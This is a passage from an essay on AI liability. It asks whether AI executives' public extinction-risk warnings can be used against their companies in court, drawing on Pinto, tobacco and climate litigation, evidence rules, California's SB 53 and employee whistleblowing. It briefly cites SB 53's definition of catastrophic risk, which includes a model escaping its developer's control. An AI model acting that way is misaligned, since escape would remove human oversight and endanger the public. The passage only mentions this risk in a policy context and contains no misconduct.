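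The companies hadn't responded when ABC News published its report. They will probably argue that Congress and the state legislature should decide whether AI development may continue, and that a court shouldn't shut down a legal business because of a prediction. Meta could also call p(doom) estimates guesswork without embarrassment, but Anthropic would have to explain why a court should disregard an estimate by its own chief executive. It could truthfully say that he never offered the figure as a scientific measurement.

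### Belief, danger and motive

The table sorts the four cases by what lawyers wanted the leaders' fears to prove.

| Case | What the fears were meant to prove | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. Altman | That the danger is real, through Russell and the leaders' estimates | The judge barred testimony about extinction |
| Musk v. Altman | Why Musk helped to found a charity | The jury heard him say that AI could kill everyone |
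| Kaufmyn's trial | Potentially, that a protester's fear was reasonable | A judge quashed Altman's subpoena, and the jury convicted her |
| Florida's suit | That Altman and OpenAI knew of the danger and put profit first | Allegation only |
| Florida's suit, paragraph 268 | That ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits | Allegation only |
| The nonprofits' suit | That the danger is real and the companies know it | Allegation only |

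None of these rulings decided whether a leader's words prove awareness of a risk. Juries have clearly heard such statements used only to show motive, when a plaintiff talked about his own fear. The only use a judge has clearly refused is as proof of the danger, in a case that didn't depend on that proof.

Belief is the easiest of the three to prove with a quotation, because a party's own words are admissible against it and are good evidence of what it was thinking. But both pending suits can succeed without proof of belief. Florida's can because "should have known" is enough for several of its claims, and the nonprofits' can because the statute they are suing under doesn't require a guilty mind. Belief would matter most for punitive damages, which Florida has asked for, and the state will need to prove beliefs about ChatGPT rather than about superintelligence to get them.

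The nonprofits' case is the most likely to produce a ruling on whether the warnings are evidence of real danger. A judge, not a jury, decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so the worry about prejudice largely disappears. The remaining question is whether anybody's estimate has a reliable basis, which Gonzalez Rogers could mostly leave aside. The San Francisco judge may also avoid it, for example by holding that the nonprofits lost nothing of their own, or by only ordering the companies to prevent further break-ins.

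## Should open warnings count against those who give them?

In the best-known lawsuits about corporate knowledge, companies kept what they knew to themselves, whereas AI leaders have warned of the danger publicly, in essays and on stage. Their openness rules out some of the accusations that succeeded in those cases, but it also gives their opponents statements to quote in court. Leaders who expect this may stop speaking publicly about the danger.

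### Companies that kept quiet

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and it burst into flames. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with terrible burns. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the fuel tank had already failed in Ford's own crash tests at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Engineers sent the test results to executives, who approved production anyway.

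Grimshaw needed this evidence for punitive damages but not for compensation, because a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. The court held that Ford's managers had shown "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury, and it upheld an award of $3.5 million, which the trial judge had cut from the jury's $125 million.

Unlike Ford, which said nothing about its fuel tanks, the tobacco companies lied about cigarettes. Starting in 1954, they told the public for more than forty years that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) describes what they said in private. William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that he never talked to a colleague in research who denied that smoking causes disease. In 1971 the company's president said on television that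 cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

This evidence proved that the executives intended to defraud smokers, since they had denied things that their own researchers accepted. The government won its case under a racketeering law, and the appeal court upheld most of the judgment. But the offence was fraud, not selling a product the companies knew was deadly. The trial judge even found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back safer designs.

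Cities and states now make similar accusations against oil companies. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, compared the forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did, while the company's public statements cast doubt on the science. (Two of the three researchers have given expert input to some of the lawsuits, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the forecasts against the thermometer.)

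In *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP* (2023), the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court allowed one of these suits to proceed. Honolulu claims that the companies knew about the danger, failed to warn customers and ran a disinformation campaign, and that this increased fossil fuel use and so damaged the city. The trial judge had pointed out that if Honolulu won, the companies could keep selling as much fuel as they liked, provided they made the required disclosures and didn't mislead anyone.

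Boulder, Colorado, originally made a broader accusation, that the oil companies "knowingly caused and contributed to" climate change while concealing the dangers, as quoted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025). That court let the suit continue without judging its merits. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in October 2026, still without a trial, Boulder's lawyer told the justices, "It's about deception and about producers," and denied that it was about emissions, as Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. He had a legal reason to say so, because federal law may block suits over pollution from other states. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims, according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate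 Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

### What changes when the danger is public

An AI leader who has publicly given a 25 percent chance of disaster can't easily be accused of hiding the danger, but can't claim to have been unaware of it. If the tobacco companies' conduct was wrong because they concealed the danger, the leader hasn't committed the same wrong. Under the Honolulu judge's reasoning, a company that makes full disclosure may continue its business.

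The Pinto case is more useful to the critics, because Ford's conduct would still have been wrong if Ford had been honest about it. Suppose Ford had advertised that the tank might burst in a 21-mile-per-hour collision, and that it had decided not to spend $15.30 on a repair. Nobody could have called that fraud, but a jury would have found conscious disregard even more easily. The warning would have led some buyers to choose another car, but Richard Grimshaw, a passenger, might still have been in the Pinto.

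A critic who relies on the Pinto case still has to identify the AI equivalent of the $15.30 repair. Ford's engineers had priced the parts and tested some of them in crashes, but no one has comparable figures for delaying a model.

A company can also be open about one danger while deceiving people about another. The tobacco companies sold low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers as a healthier choice, although they knew that people who switched would inhale more deeply and cover the ventilation holes with their fingers. An AI company could similarly warn that the technology is dangerous and present itself as the safe supplier. If its executives knew that their safety work made no difference, the sales pitch would be fraudulent even though the warning was true. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence makes such fraud harder to allege against Anthropic, at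 least on that subject. But a general warning about superintelligence does not inform customers of a defect in the chatbot they are using now.

### What a warning does for users and bystanders

A warning lets a user decide whether a product is worth the danger. If an adult reads that a mushroom is poisonous and eats it anyway, the shopkeeper can answer most complaints by pointing to the warning. Courts have accepted the defense that the user knew the danger even from companies that didn't deserve it. According to FindLaw's *The Federal Government's RICO Suit Against Big Tobacco*, individual smokers often lost their lawsuits when the companies argued that smokers knew the risks, even though the companies had spent decades denying them.

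The answer doesn't work as a reply to bystanders. A label on a cigarette packet informs the smoker, but it doesn't protect a child in the back seat of the smoker's car, who would still breathe the smoke after reading it. Some bystanders can protect themselves if they hear about a danger in time. A company that uses explosives, for example, sounds a siren so that people can walk away from the blast.

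The nurse in Nairobi can't avoid the risk from a superintelligence, but a warning might still help her politically. She and millions of others can press their governments to act, and governments can hardly regulate a danger they don't know about. This benefit counts in favour of leaders who have spoken openly, but a company undoes much of it if it warns the public and then lobbies against binding rules.

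A leader who warns the public has met an obligation to be honest and may have made it easier for others to prevent the harm. But the leader still doesn't have anyone's permission to impose the risk, just as the driver didn't get permission by saying "one in ten" while turning onto the bridge.

### Silence and use as consent

A defender might reply that the public has given permission by its behaviour. The warnings have been in the newspapers since 2023, most people have not objected, and hundreds of millions of them use AI.

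Silence can sometimes amount to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), imagines a chairman who tells the board that he is moving the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed. Simmons thinks silence has this effect only under certain conditions:

- People know that someone is asking for their consent.
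- They have a reasonable time in which to object, and they know when it ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting won't cost them dearly.

The public's silence about AI doesn't meet even the first condition. No frontier lab has asked the public for permission to go ahead, set a deadline for replies or promised to stop if enough people refused. The 2023 extinction statement called for treating the danger as a priority, which is almost the opposite of asking people to accept it. The public also hasn't been entirely silent, since some companies face lawsuits and protests.

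Using AI looks more like consent, because people choose to do it. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by that reasoning, a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

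A chatbot user can leave more easily than Hume's passenger, but closing an account doesn't protect the user from a catastrophe. Let *b* be the benefit of using AI and *R* the expected harm from a catastrophe, which one person's choice hardly affects. Using AI is worth *b* − *R* to that person, and refusing to use it is worth −*R*. The difference is *b*, so it makes sense to use AI whenever it is useful at all, however large *R* is. Someone who thinks the companies should be shut down immediately can therefore sensibly ask a chatbot for help with a tax return.

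A user's subscription pays for a tiny part of the next model, and Glover, who argued that tiny contributions to a harm still count, would say that customers share some of the responsibility. That is a reason to criticise customers, but it doesn't show that they have accepted the danger for themselves, and they can't accept it for people who have never used the product.

### Would executives learn to say nothing?

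Imagine two chief executives who both privately believe there is a 25 percent chance of disaster. One says so in an interview and the other talks about curing diseases. If plaintiffs quote the first and have nothing to quote from the second, the next chief executive will talk about curing diseases too. The labs would be no less dangerous, and the public and legislators would know less about what the labs' leaders think.

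The tobacco companies reacted to the threat of lawsuits in much this way. According to the D.C. Circuit, the trial judge found that they had suppressed documents and research partly to avoid or limit their liability. They were also reluctant to research secondhand smoke themselves because the results might be unfavourable, so they set up a jointly funded centre that looked independent. A company that fears what its tests might show may stop running them, which is worse than keeping the results quiet.

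There is less evidence of this among AI companies. Amodei and Altman toned down their warnings about jobs before their companies' listings, and Ma reports that Amodei now calls AI a multiplier of output. The timing suggests commercial pressure but doesn't prove it, since they may have changed their minds about employment. But OpenAI's leaders sounded more alarmed about extinction as their listing approached, and Anthropic put an existential warning into its registration statement.

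Coxon's remark that executives soften their language for the press is more relevant. But the reason he gave, as quoted by Axios, was that they want "to sound sensible", which is a fear of looking foolish rather than of being sued. Hubinger and Marks warned of extinction under their own names while working for a company that was about to go public.

These examples don't show that executives would keep speaking openly if a court penalized them for it, which no court has yet done. Companies can stop speaking quickly. In June 2024, when Canada tightened its law on misleading environmental claims, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil-sands producers, removed almost everything from its website. The group was removing boasts about reducing emissions, not warnings, but a company could delete warnings just as quickly.

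### Announcing a risk as a licence to run it

The opposite problem is that people who give warnings may be excused too easily. If announcing a risk excused the person who took it, a driver could avoid blame for crossing an unsafe bridge by mentioning the danger first. The most reckless executives would then have the most reason to give warnings, and each warning would mean less.

Some experimental evidence suggests that disclosure can make people behave worse. In a study published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. On average, these advisers suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. The advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had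 been warned, or they may have expected the guessers to discount the advice. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough. Giving advice about a jar of coins is very different from building a frontier model, so the experiment only makes the worry about licensing more plausible.

Both worries can be met by treating a company that warns no more leniently for its conduct than one that keeps quiet, and treating a company that conceals more harshly than either. Liggett, the smallest of the big American cigarette makers, shows how this can work. It broke with the other companies by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. It also restricted its advertising, put disclosures on its packets and helped the government with its cases. The trial judge gave Liggett credit for these actions as well as the admission, found that it had left the conspiracy, and imposed no injunction on it,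 while the manufacturers that went on misleading the public had to obey a long list of orders. But Liggett's admission didn't erase what it had done earlier.

How much harsher the law must be on concealment depends on how often concealment fails. Suppose a jury would make a company pay $1 billion if it was convinced that the executives knew about a danger. Suppose also that the plaintiffs could convince it 90 percent of the time if the executives had warned the public, but only 40 percent of the time if they had kept quiet, because somebody has to find the emails. Let *D* be an extra penalty for concealment. Keeping quiet is the more expensive choice only if

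0.4 × ($1 billion + *D*) > 0.9 × $1 billion,

which means that *D* must be more than $1.25 billion. If inspectors and whistleblowers raised the 40 percent to 80, *D* would only have to be more than $125 million.

Courts can already punish some attempts to hide what a company knew. In the tobacco case, the judge sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and the Justice Department notes that her findings covered eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level". Merely keeping quiet, however, is usually legal unless the company has a duty to speak.

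### Keeping warnings out of court

One way to protect candour is to stop plaintiffs from using open warnings as evidence against those who give them. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives similar protection to repairs. If a landlord mends a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent. Without this rule, a cautious lawyer might advise the landlord to leave the stair broken. The tenant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the stair could have been repaired if the landlord denies this.

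Many states also protect apologies. California keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence, but not admissions of fault, while Colorado protects doctors who admit fault to a patient. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws didn't reduce malpractice liability as their supporters had hoped, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. Patients may first learn from an apology that something went wrong, and their lawyers can then look for other evidence.

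Neither rule covers a warning given before any harm occurs. A better model is the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1998, when engineers feared that computers would misread the year 2000. Companies were reluctant to tell each other what might fail, in case a customer later quoted them in a lawsuit. The Act generally stopped plaintiffs from using such a disclosure against the company that made it to prove that its contents were true. Courts could lift the protection in cases of fraud or bad faith.

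A similar law for AI would hurt plaintiffs fairly little, because a leader's estimate of the risk is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. It would hurt them more if it also stopped them from using a warning to prove what the leader believed, which matters for punitive damages. Any such law should still allow test results, incident reports and internal emails as evidence, or companies would start labelling all of them as warnings. A company that can keep its warning from the jury also shouldn't be able to use it to argue, as the tobacco companies did, that the victims knew the risks.

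### Making disclosure compulsory

If every company has to disclose, an executive can't avoid trouble by keeping quiet. California took this approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model that escapes its developer's control. The largest developers must:

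- publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- publish a summary of those assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

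SB 53 requires procedures and assessments from AI companies, but not a p(doom) from their chief executives. Procedures and assessments are more useful to a regulator, and outsiders can check them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive whose honest estimate turned out to be wrong would have a defence. The reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, which should make companies a little less afraid to be frank in them.

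The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the example above, keeping quiet saved a company $500 million on average, so it wouldn't reveal anything really damaging just to avoid the fine. Companies may also redact trade secrets and can describe their procedures vaguely.

Compulsory warnings can also give companies the licence that critics fear. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal law on cigarette labels blocked smokers from claiming that the companies should have given stronger warnings in their advertisements, though smokers could still sue for fraud. A legislature that requires AI companies to disclose risks can avoid this result by stating that disclosure is no defence to a claim about the danger itself.

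### Employees who warn

The most specific warnings have come from employees, who have less control than a chief executive over what happens to them after they speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to allow criticism over risks, set up anonymous ways to report them, and not retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed.

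SB 53 grants part of this. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger. The report must go to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and published his warning on X, so the law would probably not have protected him if he had stayed. Hubinger does work on safety, but a personal estimate of more than 10 percent over ten years isn't a report of a specific danger, and he also gave it to the public rather than to an official.

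There is good reason to give reports to officials the strongest protection, since an official can demand the evidence and keep trade secrets confidential. But officials may do nothing, and the nurse in Nairobi can't vote for any of them. Under the federal rules of evidence, a public post like Hubinger's can probably be used against Anthropic, which gives a company's lawyers another reason to want its researchers to stop writing such posts. If legislators want to keep hearing from people like Hubinger, they will have to forbid companies to silence them, and may also have to limit how plaintiffs can use employees' statements of personal opinion.
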